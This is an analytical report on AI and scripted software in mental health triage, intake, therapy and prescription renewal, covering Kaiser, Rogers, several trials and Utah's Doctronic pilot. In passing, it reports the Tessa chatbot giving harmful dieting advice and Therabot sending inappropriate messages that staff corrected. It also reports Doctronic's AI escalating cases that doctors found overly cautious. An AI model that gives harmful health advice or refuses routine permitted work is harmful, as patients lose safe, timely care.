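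Since January 2024, according to the union, clerical staff have taken most of these calls. They need only a high school diploma. They ask scripted questions, and the answers determine where the caller goes. The calls typically last less than three minutes. Anyone whose answers suggest a risk of self-harm is transferred to a licensed clinician at a regional centre, but therapists told the union that no clinician reviews the other decisions. NUHW (2025) had already complained to the state about this system. Much of it resembles NHS 111, and like NHS 111 it relies mainly on cheaper staff with a script, so if therapists were replaced, it was by other people rather than by software.

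Software does the whole job only in the "e-visit", which Kaiser introduced for anxiety and depression in 2023. A member logs in, answers up to 15 multiple-choice questions, and gets a recommendation within seconds. The complaint includes screenshots from four e-visits between April and June 2026, one at each level of severity.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the e-visit offered |
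|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management, self-care apps, classes, or contact with a local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The person in the last row had given the worst possible answer to every question. The e-visit offered two ways to book a therapist, with no indication of how soon the appointment should be. On the Friendship Bench in Harare, a score of 20 out of 27 on the full version of the same depression questionnaire was enough to send a patient to a clinical psychologist. Kaiser's patient with severe symptoms would also have reached a professional eventually, but she would have had to choose a provider and book the appointment herself.

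The maximum score is 24 rather than 27 because the e-visit omits one of the questionnaire's nine questions, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The eight that the union lists cover mood, interest, sleep, energy, appetite, self-esteem, concentration and movement. Kaiser instead addresses suicide on the opening page, where it states that the e-visit is for non-urgent concerns only and tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to call their local clinic. Rosa could read this, decide that counting tablets was not quite an emergency, and answer every question without a chance to mention the tablets.

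The question about suicide may have been left out deliberately, because a service that asks it must have someone ready to respond to the answer day and night. But under the notice, patients have to take the first step in getting more help, and depressed people often play down their symptoms, as one of Kaiser's therapists pointed out in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

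Kaiser told CalMatters that the e-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity". It added that licensed professionals still make clinical decisions, that a phone number appears during the process and that the tool is only one route to care. An earlier Kaiser blog post about its e-visits, which cover some 30 complaints, promised that a health professional reviews the answers and replies within four hours. The union considers such a review impossible because the recommendations appear so quickly. The promise could still be true if someone looks at the answers later, but the review would then come after patients have received the recommendations. Kaiser has not explained whether this is what happens.

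The first part of Kaiser's statement may well be right. Adding up points and comparing the total with a threshold takes no AI, and the four results are consistent with a tool that does only that. Whether the tool uses AI matters much less to the patient than whether a qualified person sees her answers before she acts on the recommendation, and a simple scoring rule can remove that person from the process as completely as a language model can.

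#### Whether anyone lost a job

Harimandir Khalsa, a therapist at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre, told NPR that her triage team had shrunk from nine people to three and that phone representatives now did the work (*AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, 2026). Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who had done triage in Oakland since 2019, moved to other duties in May 2025. Neither described Kaiser dismissing any of their colleagues.

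In a message to staff two days before the strike, however, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said that its number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California had grown 25% over five years, and that there had never been a reduction in force among them. Both accounts can be true, because Kaiser can hire more therapists for treatment while taking therapists off triage. That might be a sensible use of scarce clinicians if the cheaper triage still finds the people who can't wait.

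There is little evidence so far for the larger claim that AI is replacing Kaiser's therapists. The company told NPR in April that it was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British firm that makes AI assistants for mental health services, but was not using them. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said she had not yet seen AI replace any job in mental health care. The therapists' fears are mostly about the future, and the contract talks explain some of them. In Southern California, according to a fact sheet by NUHW (2026), Kaiser agreed that new technology "is not to replace but to assist" staff. In Northern California it refused the same wording, saying it needed flexibility, and offered a joint committee that would make recommendations on AI. Kaiser Permanente (2026) complained that the union had rejected the committee without discussing it, while NUHW called the committee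 powerless because Kaiser could ignore its advice.

#### Evidence of harm to patients

The union and its members have described cases of delayed or inadequate care. NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025) reports that a patient who had recently attempted suicide got a non-urgent appointment more than a week away, though it attributes this to a phone operator rather than software. In Romeo's *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (2026), Khalsa said she had seen delays of weeks and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. She said that as many as a third of her calls on a typical day came from people who had struggled to get the right care. Another psychologist said that patients she referred for severe depression or delusions sometimes never heard back or ended up in a group class.

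These people know the work and have no obvious reason to invent patients, but they are in a labour dispute. Two unions that support limits on medical AI, including NUHW, also help fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article. Another difficulty is that the remaining triage clinicians see the patients for whom the new system has gone wrong, because someone whom the e-visit sent to a suitable therapist has no reason to phone Khalsa.

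Marcucci-Morris says the patients who reach her are much sicker than before, CalMatters reported, and she attributes this to triage that wrongly lets them wait. But if the new system sends people with mild and moderate symptoms to outside companies, as the screenshots suggest, Kaiser's own therapists would see sicker patients even if every triage decision were correct. Her account would be stronger with a comparison of how long suicidal patients waited before and after 2024, but only Kaiser can make that comparison.

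Regulators have at least some of the necessary access. California's Department of Managed Health Care told CalMatters that it was investigating the e-visit complaint, the first it had received from a union about algorithms in behavioural health care. In February 2025 the department had already concluded, in a survey passage quoted by NUHW, that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients were properly screened for suicide risk. A year later the US Department of Labor announced a settlement in which Kaiser would pay at least $28.3 million to members who had gone elsewhere for care. The settlement resolved allegations that Kaiser had too few providers and had used patients' answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser told Romeo that this matter did not involve AI.

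Kaiser's problems with access also predate this software. The state fined it $4 million over long waits in 2014, when licensed therapists still did the triage, and in 2023 it agreed to a $50 million fine over delays in care. Any fair comparison between the software and the earlier system has to include the earlier system's delays.

Politicians have mostly sided with the therapists, with limited effect. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*), but the resolution can't compel the company to comply. A state bill, SB 903, would have allowed AI to score a mental health questionnaire but left the interpretation to a licensed professional, which is close to the point in dispute over the e-visit. The governor vetoed it in September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's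 *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He also vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who override an algorithm.

### AI intake at Rogers Behavioral Health

Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider with facilities in ten states, uses Limbic's software to conduct intake conversations that staff used to have. Rogers announced the partnership in late 2024, and by August 2025 Limbic was describing an intake chatbot and a voice agent there, with "real-time routing and prioritization" of patients.

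Workers told Romeo that more patients had since ended up in the wrong kind of care. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, described someone at very severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed but joined the least intensive programme in her building. She estimated that her groups of eight or more typically included at least one person who should not have been there. A former therapist at another site said the new intake seemed to leave out questions about past aggression. Rogers replied that the AI only gathers information and that "only licensed Rogers clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions".

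If Rogers is right, this is augmentation, and a clinician made the decision that put Quinlan's patient in the wrong programme. The software could still have contributed to the mistake, because a clinician who decides from a summary depends on the chatbot's questions, and if none covered violence, the summary may look complete anyway. The person who used to do the interview would have heard hesitation or anger and could have asked another question. However, the evidence is a few workers' recollections, with no count of wrong placements before Limbic arrived. Rogers' staff were also organising a union at the time, and voted 54 to 4 to join NUHW in April 2026.

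### AI nurses in hospitals

Hospital nurses have protested against AI too, though most products sold as "AI nurses" do less than the name suggests. Hippocratic AI, an American start-up, drew attention in 2024 by advertising its agents at $9 an hour, far below a nurse's pay. The agents phone patients, for example to prepare them for a procedure or check on them after they go home, and the company says they do not diagnose. Where hospitals made such calls before, a nurse often made them. Hospitals that use the agents have generally presented them as a way to give nurses more time at the bedside, and there is no well-documented case of a hospital dismissing its ward nurses and replacing them with AI.

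Some nurses' complaints concern the supervisor's role instead. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) reports that call-centre nurses at Kaiser believe the software that monitors their work, along with other AI tools, puts speed and savings ahead of safety. The software hasn't replaced the nurses, who still take the calls, but this kind of monitoring can look like supervision while providing little of it. The supervisor in Cape Town used recordings to help providers improve. A system that mainly measures how fast a nurse gets through her calls may discourage her from spending ten more minutes on one that worries her.

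### Why these failures do not add up to a failure rate

Each of these services was short of qualified staff before it brought in the software. The change removed most of the unplanned contact between patients and someone who could depart from the script. NHS 111 and Kaiser's phone line kept a handover to a clinician, but it happens only if the caller's answers trigger it or the handler senses something is wrong. With Tessa and the e-visit, patients largely had to decide for themselves whether they were too ill for the service. Independent researchers compared the new service with the old one only in the NHS 111 pilots.

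That leaves a collection of failures, and it is natural to ask how common they are. The number that becomes public depends on more than how often the software fails:

**published failures = contacts × failure rate × share that someone notices and makes public**

Suppose five serious failures become public in a service with 10,000 contacts. The service failed ten times (0.1%) if half of all failures become public, but 1,000 times (10%) if only one in 200 does. The five known failures are consistent with either rate, and for most of these services the number of contacts is also uncertain. NUHW, for example, says that thousands of Kaiser members go through the new triage each week but gives no exact count.

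The last term also differs between people and software. Tessa's advice left a written record that Maxwell could photograph, and a chatbot telling people with eating disorders to diet is newsworthy. A tired volunteer who said something harmful on the phone in 2019 left no record. But a helpline worker who kept making the same mistake had colleagues and two supervisors who might have stopped her, while a software fault can reach every user until someone outside complains. Publicity could therefore either exaggerate or hide how much worse software is than staff.

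People who publicize failures have their own reasons for doing so. A union in contract talks collects bad cases, and the employer responds with the number of clinicians it has hired, which doesn't show whether triage finds suicidal patients. William Mead's death led to a national inquiry partly because his mother campaigned for one. Services that replaced staff without incident would rarely make the news, so the lack of a well-documented success is weak evidence that there are none.

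To get a usable rate, a clinician would need to reassess patients from a random sample of contacts, including those that seemed to go well, without knowing what the software had recommended. Doing the same for the human service before it closed would provide the comparison that all these disputes lack. NHS 111 could do much of this from its recordings, and doctors in Utah's prescription pilots check each early decision before they reduce their oversight. Kaiser could phone a few hundred people on the day they complete an e-visit and ask the question about suicide that the questionnaire leaves out.

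## Trials of AI in delegated care, and the people each kept in place

Randomized trials can supply the comparison that those disputes lack, because researchers decide in advance whom to follow and count everyone, including the people for whom nothing went wrong. But researchers must also keep participants safe, so they usually have people screen patients, read the software's messages or take over in an emergency. A good result then reflects the combined work of the software and those people, and a health service that buys only the software can't assume its results will be as good.

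### A scripted app and local mothers in Pakistan

The best result comes from a trial in rural Pakistan of the digital version of the Thinking Healthy Programme. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* reports that the trial randomized 70 villages and recruited 980 pregnant women with major depression. In half the villages, Lady Health Workers delivered the standard programme, as they had in the original trial. In the other half, 50 local "peers", who had experience of motherhood but not of health care, took a tablet to each patient's home. Three months after the birth, 92.3% of the peers' patients no longer had major depression, compared with 83.5% of the Lady Health Workers' patients.

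The non-inferiority margin was 10 percentage points, and the tablet version did 8.9 points better, with a confidence interval from 4.3 to 13.6. Six months after the birth, the rates were 92.0% and 89.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The tablet version therefore seems to have sped up recovery, which matters to a woman with a newborn, without increasing the share of women who had recovered by six months.

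The app was scripted and contained no generative AI. *Technology-assisted peer therapy* (Atif, Nazir and colleagues, 2022) describes how specialists and local people, including women who had been depressed, turned the manual into short stories for animated characters. The peer can play, pause and rewind the story. After each segment of at most three minutes, she stops it and discusses with the woman how it compares with the woman's own life. If the woman is struggling with a goal, a menu suggests ways round the problem. The trial is good evidence for recorded therapy in the company of a sympathetic neighbour, but it doesn't show how a language model would do in place of the recordings.

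The peers had 18 hours of training. Assessors scored them in role-plays afterwards, then again after six and twelve months. Four trainers, who had worked on mental health trials for a year or two, taught the peers and supervised them in groups. A specialist supervised the trainers online. The app recorded the length of each session, each woman's progress and any adverse events.

The trial's protocol, *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy delivered by peers versus standard cognitive behavior therapy* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2023), describes the safety arrangements. Supervision was to be monthly, and peers were to watch for suicide attempts, domestic violence and worsening illness throughout treatment. If a woman seemed to be in danger, the research team would tell the local primary care physician, with or without her consent. An independent committee monitored safety. The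 charity that ran the service paid the peers a small stipend and had agreements with the public health centres, so someone was accountable for the peers' work.

Most of the seven parts of supervision therefore remained in some form. Observation was the weakest, since the published methods mention role-plays and automatic time records but don't mention anyone listening to real sessions. That may matter less with a script, because a peer can't drift far from a protocol that the tablet plays aloud. Escalation depended heavily on the peer's alertness. The app's routine questionnaire, which women complete every three months, asks about low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry, but not about suicide. During the trial, two women, one in each group, got worse because of domestic violence, and both were referred to a public health facility.

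The researchers are right that the programme worked "without the need for day-to-day specialist supervision", but they also say that peers need a certified professional in overall charge and an organisation that can refer patients through the health system.

The trial changed the provider, how the therapy was delivered and the chain of supervision all at once, so it is hard to say what produced the quicker recovery. Lady Health Workers have many other duties, and peers might have done better because they had more time. But Atif and colleagues report that in earlier trials in India and Pakistan, peers without an app had achieved only small gains over enhanced usual care. A group of Lady Health Workers with tablets would have helped separate these explanations.

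During the trial, the tablet version cost more to deliver than the standard programme, at $69 per woman against $59. Gibbs, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of a technology-assisted peer-delivered perinatal mental health intervention in Pakistan*, estimate that in wider use the tablet version would cost $24 and the standard programme $44. They assume that each peer would see 40 women a year, compared with about six in the trial. A monthly supervision meeting would then have to cover more than six times as many patients. The programme might still work with such caseloads, but the trial did not test them.

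### AI feedback on therapy exercises in Sweden

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which the software did write its own sentences. The trial tested a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which adults worked through alone. Four of the six groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Two of these groups received it from human therapists, mostly psychology students in their final term, and two from OpenAI's models. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about who had written the feedback and misled the other. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth stayed on a waiting list.

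The main outcome was a social anxiety score from 0 to 68, on which participants averaged about 40 at the start. After the course, people with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The trial did not show non-inferiority, because the interval extended past 3.32 points worse, the most the researchers had decided to tolerate. AI feedback could be slightly better than a therapist's, or worse by nearly twice that margin.

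The trial was too small to have had much chance of doing so. The researchers planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. Hlynsson and colleagues put the probability that the two kinds of feedback were equivalent, within the margin, at 79%, that AI was meaningfully worse at 17%, and that it was meaningfully better at 4%. These figures suggest that the two were probably similar, but the team registered the trial only in April 2026, as recruitment was ending, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the original plan.

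A further problem with the comparison is that people who received feedback of either kind did no better than those who took the course alone. Their scores were about one point worse, with an interval from 4.7 points better to 6.6 points worse. If a therapist's feedback adds nothing to the course, even useless AI feedback will match it. But only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group provided final scores, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison between AI and therapists hard to interpret.

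The course itself did much better. The five groups that took it finished 13.6 points below the waiting-list group, a large effect. This is respectable evidence that structured self-help works for people like these participants, 60% of whom had been to university.

A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none of them. Participants therefore read the model's own words, but the psychologist could have stopped a bad message. The researchers had excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide, a suicide attempt in the previous three months or severe depression. They recorded no serious adverse event due to the treatment, but 11 people, about one in ten of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire about negative effects at the end. A service that screens people on the first day therefore still has to watch for danger later.

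Before the course, 74% of those who rated both options found human feedback more credible than AI feedback. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the main barrier to AI support may therefore be patients' expectations rather than its results. Their data only weakly supports this, because the results don't establish whether AI feedback is as good as human feedback or whether anyone needs the feedback.

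### Advice to health workers in Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya

AI can also give a health worker the second opinion she would otherwise seek from a supervisor. Even a good answer helps a patient only if the worker asked the right question, the advice fits that patient, and she follows it.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,600 questions from about 100 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts rated answers to some 500 of them from five language models and from local doctors and nurses. All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every measure, and they did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. This is a strong result, but no patients were involved. The answers also depend on what the worker notices and thinks is worth mentioning. If she has not noticed that a child is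 unusually sleepy, neither a model nor a doctor can take it into account.

#### Second opinions in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice improved health workers' decisions about real patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. The worker wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided all the treatment, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan. For 491 patients, the physicians saw the two versions in random order, without labels.

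After seeing the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that by less than one percentage point, a difference that chance could explain. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points, from 38%, but workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

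Laboratory results were mixed too. After the advice, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each came back positive. In one case, after the model's advice to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, the worker removed the test from the plan and left the malaria drug in. The advice was sensible, and a supervisor on the phone would probably have noticed that the worker had not followed it.

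Workers did not filter the advice very well either. Of the model's recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that workers followed. If the physician's plan is the right standard, keeping a person in charge of the decision removed only a little of the unhelpful advice.

Three academic doctors reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, chosen because the physicians who had seen the patients reported serious problems or large changes. The academic doctors judged the revised plans much better. The share with any error fell by 16 percentage points in their ratings, but by only 4 in the physicians' ratings of the same patients, which could be due to chance. The disagreement seems to be mostly about high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood its long-term risks, or the physicians may have known from talking to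 the patients that more treatment would achieve little.

None of this shows whether AI made anybody healthier, because the researchers never allowed its advice to affect treatment. A physician backed up every worker, which made the study very safe for patients but a poor guide to what would happen at a village clinic without a physician.

#### A randomized trial at Penda Health

At Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI's advice did affect treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. About half had AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the notes as the officer types them and comments unprompted. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and measured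 whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers had divided their time very differently among the clinics. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a slightly lower failure rate with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit in the first two weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

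The notes improved much more clearly. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases, so a good deal of useful advice apparently went unused. The panel thought the officers' decision on whether to follow it was justified in 28% of cases.

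In Kano, too, reviewers of the notes saw more improvement than people who dealt with the patients. Better notes may still lead to better health over a longer period. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her discover a baby's heart defect, which she heard through her stethoscope and a specialist confirmed. Without the tool, she said, the child "would have just gone home". A missed defect like that might well not count as a treatment failure within 14 days. But one case can't show how often the tool helps, and this one also required an officer who could examine the child and a specialist who could see him.

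Penda also kept its existing audits, peer review and performance feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think may have left less for the AI to improve. Weaker clinics might gain more, but they would also have fewer people to notice the 4% of alerts with bad advice, so the trial's reassuring safety record may not carry over to them. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

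### Therapy chatbots and the staff behind them

A therapy chatbot replaces more of the provider's work than any of these tools. In the best-known trial of a generative one, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the other half were on a waitlist. Among people with depression, scores on the standard 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6 points with the chatbot and by less than 3 without it.

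Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate Therabot messages, such as medical advice. The researchers had also excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. The trial therefore shows that Therabot supervised by clinical staff did better than a waiting list. Without those staff, nobody would have followed up the 28 messages, and the average depression score might have been much the same.

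Trials of other generative tools have also kept people involved. The Romanian students who used a Claude-based chatbot also met counsellors every week. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an observational study in which patients used an AI tool alongside group therapy led by clinicians. They also cite a trial of AI feedback in a self-guided course for depression, and a trial of two smartphone treatments for social anxiety delivered entirely by AI. In at least three of these five studies, staff either monitored the AI or treated the same patients. No therapist delivered the treatment in the other two, though researchers may still have been watching for emergencies. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that left suicidal people alone with a chatbot, so there is least evidence about the situation Rosa was in at one in the morning.

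| Study | What the software did | Who stayed | Compared with | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Played scripted therapy | A peer at each session, trainers, a remote specialist | Lady Health Workers with specialist supervisors | Quicker recovery, no clear difference at six months |
| Sweden | Wrote feedback on exercises | A psychologist who read every message | Feedback from therapists | Non-inferiority not shown |
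| Rwanda | Answered written questions | No patients involved | Answers from doctors and nurses | Not measured |
| Nigeria | Commented on care plans | A physician who treated every patient | The worker's plan before the advice | Not measured |
| Kenya | Commented on notes during visits | The clinical officer; audits and peer review | Clinical officers without the tool | No significant difference in treatment failure |
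| Therabot | Conducted the conversations | Staff who monitored them and stepped in | A waiting list | Fewer symptoms |

### Whether AI is better than no care

Most people in poorer countries who need treatment for a mental disorder never get any. Advocates of AI in delegated care often argue that if an AI service helps these people at all, health systems should offer it now, even if it doesn't match a supervised lay worker, rather than wait for supervisors they can't train or pay. Waiting also harms people, but that harm doesn't appear in incident reports.

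This is a serious argument, and it needs four premises:

1. The people who use the service would otherwise get no care.
2. The service helps them more than nothing would.
3. Any harm to a minority does not outweigh the benefit to the rest.
4. The service does not take the place of better care, now or later.

There is good evidence that software can help more than nothing. People who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list, and so did people who took the Swedish course, even those who had no feedback at all. The Pakistani paper cites evidence that a quarter to a third of untreated depressive episodes end by themselves within three to six months, so without a comparison group, any service could claim those recoveries as its own. Participants in these trials had volunteered and been screened, so people who have never had any care may benefit less.

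It is less certain that AI would reach those people. In the villages where Atif and colleagues designed their app, only about a third of the women had independent access to a mobile phone, and half or more could not read. A chatbot would have missed most of them. The peers reached them by bringing the tablet and operating it themselves. AI on its own fills gaps in care mainly for people who have a phone, can read and are willing to type out their troubles. There are a great many such people, but they are not the ones with the least care.

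The trials provide little evidence about rare harms because they excluded many of the people most at risk, kept staff on hand or were too small. Defenders of the argument can reply that someone with no care has nobody to notice danger either, so a chatbot that shows a crisis number is at worst useless to her. That will often be true, but a chatbot can also give harmful advice, as Tessa did. People with no health service may still have other help, and a chatbot may reassure someone who would otherwise have told her sister or gone to a clinic.

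#### How displacement changes the verdict

A new service rarely attracts only people who had nothing. Suppose that some of its users would otherwise have seen a supervised lay worker. The service helps the users who had no alternative and does worse by the ones it draws away. It does more good than harm overall as long as the share it draws away stays below a break-even point:

**break-even share = (result with AI − result with no care) ÷ (result with supervised care − result with no care)**

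The figures in this example are invented but plausible. Of every 100 people with depression, 30 recover without care, 45 with the AI service and 60 with a supervised lay worker. Compared with no care, the AI service adds 15 recoveries and the lay worker adds 30, so the service breaks even if 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, of its users would otherwise have seen the lay worker. If that share is 40% and the other users would have had no care, the service produces three more recoveries per 100 users.

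The same formula applies to people in danger. In this example, 10 of every 100 reach a clinician without care, 25 with an AI service that shows a phone number, and 68 with the illustrative lay service described earlier, in which a worker and her supervisor look out for danger. The AI service breaks even if about 26% of its users (15 ÷ 58) are drawn from the lay service. At 40%, it still improves average recovery, but about eight fewer of every 100 people in danger reach a clinician. A health ministry that looked only at depression scores would miss this harm and judge the service a success.

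The figure for supervised care should also reflect the care people can get, because health systems often let supervision lapse after a trial ends. If the available lay service helps only 50 in 100 people to recover and brings only 40 in 100 of those in danger to a clinician, the break-even shares rise to 75% and 50%. Critics who compare AI with the Friendship Bench as it ran in the Harare trial are holding it to a standard that few patients are offered, while supporters who compare it with no care set the standard too low in places that have a working clinic.

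By this test, the argument is strong for a service added where there was none, but weak for Tessa or Kaiser's e-visit. Most people who used those two would previously have had access to a person, so "better than nothing" was the wrong comparison, even though waits were long.

#### Later care, and who gets it

The hardest premise to check is that AI won't prevent better care later. A government that can report a chatbot in every district may feel less pressure to train supervisors, and "no care" would then be partly the result of that government's decisions. No trial that follows patients for a few months can measure this. But it would be hard to ask people who are depressed now to go without help in order to keep pressure on their government. A funder could reduce the risk by paying for AI only in addition to existing staff and by tracking how many supervisors the service employs.

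Some people object that it is unfair for the poor to get software while the rich keep their therapists. People could have made the same objection to lay workers, who also treated poorer patients and had less training than psychologists. The researchers who tested lay workers had a good answer, because large numbers of patients recovered and specialists remained available. The provider of an AI service could give the same answer, but only if someone follows its users long enough to find out how they are. A provider that loses track of people when they close the app can't show even that its service is better than nothing.

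Health systems short of specialists have options besides unsupervised software and no care. In the Pakistani villages, four trainers and a remote specialist supported 50 peers, and delivery cost $69 per woman, including tablets. Before a health system accepts an AI service without human supervision, it should find out what a similar small team would add and cost. None of these trials compared the same software with and without such a team.

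## Withdrawing doctors' review in stages, and the law on unsupervised AI care

Utah has started something close to that missing comparison. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's AI system to renew a prescription. Doctors check all of its decisions at first, and the state intends to let them check fewer as evidence of safety builds up. Nobody randomly assigns patients to more or less review, so this isn't a trial, but the state has published an unusual amount about how it plans to take doctors out of these renewals.

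The service needs special permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the relevant regulator agrees. Doctronic's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the office must approve any extension.

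A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the software checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it still works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they are complicated or contradictory, a doctor takes over. The software is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. These limits and the handover to a doctor stay in place at every stage, while doctors' review of the software's decisions decreases.

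### From every case to a sample

Published accounts of the phases differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes 250 reviewed renewals for each drug class, then random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sampling in phase two.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which all parties signed despite its title, sets most of the terms for withdrawing doctors' review. In phase one, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients in total before a renewal goes to the pharmacy (review before action). In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it has taken effect (review after action). In phase three, they check a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals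 each month.

The office later changed the first count. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of medications now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in it. So Dinsmore gives the current count correctly but leaves out phase two, and Fierce Healthcare confuses phase two with phase three.

The new count is an improvement. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes vitamin D and hay fever tablets as well as blood thinners, so under the original rule the company could have completed phase one mostly with the harmless drugs and then begun renewing blood thinners without prior review. If the groups match the contract's drug classes, of which there are at least nine, doctors will now check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The office has also removed two drugs from the list, the headache remedy butalbital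 and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

The contract is vaguer about what counts as success. Doctronic has to measure how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, but the contract sets no required level for either. The office decides whether a group of drugs may leave phase one.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all recommended renewals.

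At these rates, the AI recommends renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor approves 655 of them and questions 65. The second doctor approves about 43 of those 65, which leaves 22 that neither approves. She never sees the other 655, so her review can only raise the figure for agreement with the AI. If two doctors each questioned 9% of renewals at random, 99% would be approved by at least one doctor, but only 83% by both. The first doctor's 91% approval rate is the fairer estimate of how often a doctor agrees with the AI.

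The second doctors also upheld about a third of the first doctors' doubts. If doubts were random and the second doctors had them as often as the first, they would have questioned only 9% of these cases, so many of the cases probably were unclear in some way. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Establishing this would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently, not just a second doctor to review disputed ones.

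The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which needs high agreement rates to move to the next phase. There is no sign that they were lenient, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. A more basic problem is that they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about dizzy spells, the doctor who reads its notes may have no reason to object. The American College of Physicians has told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

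Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Over-caution wastes doctors' time and delays patients' drugs, so this is a reasonable aim, and the state said it was in no hurry. But a system that approves more requests is not quite the system the doctors checked. Tessa's operators tested one version in a trial and gave users another. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of the same risk here, because vendors may change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it had at the start.

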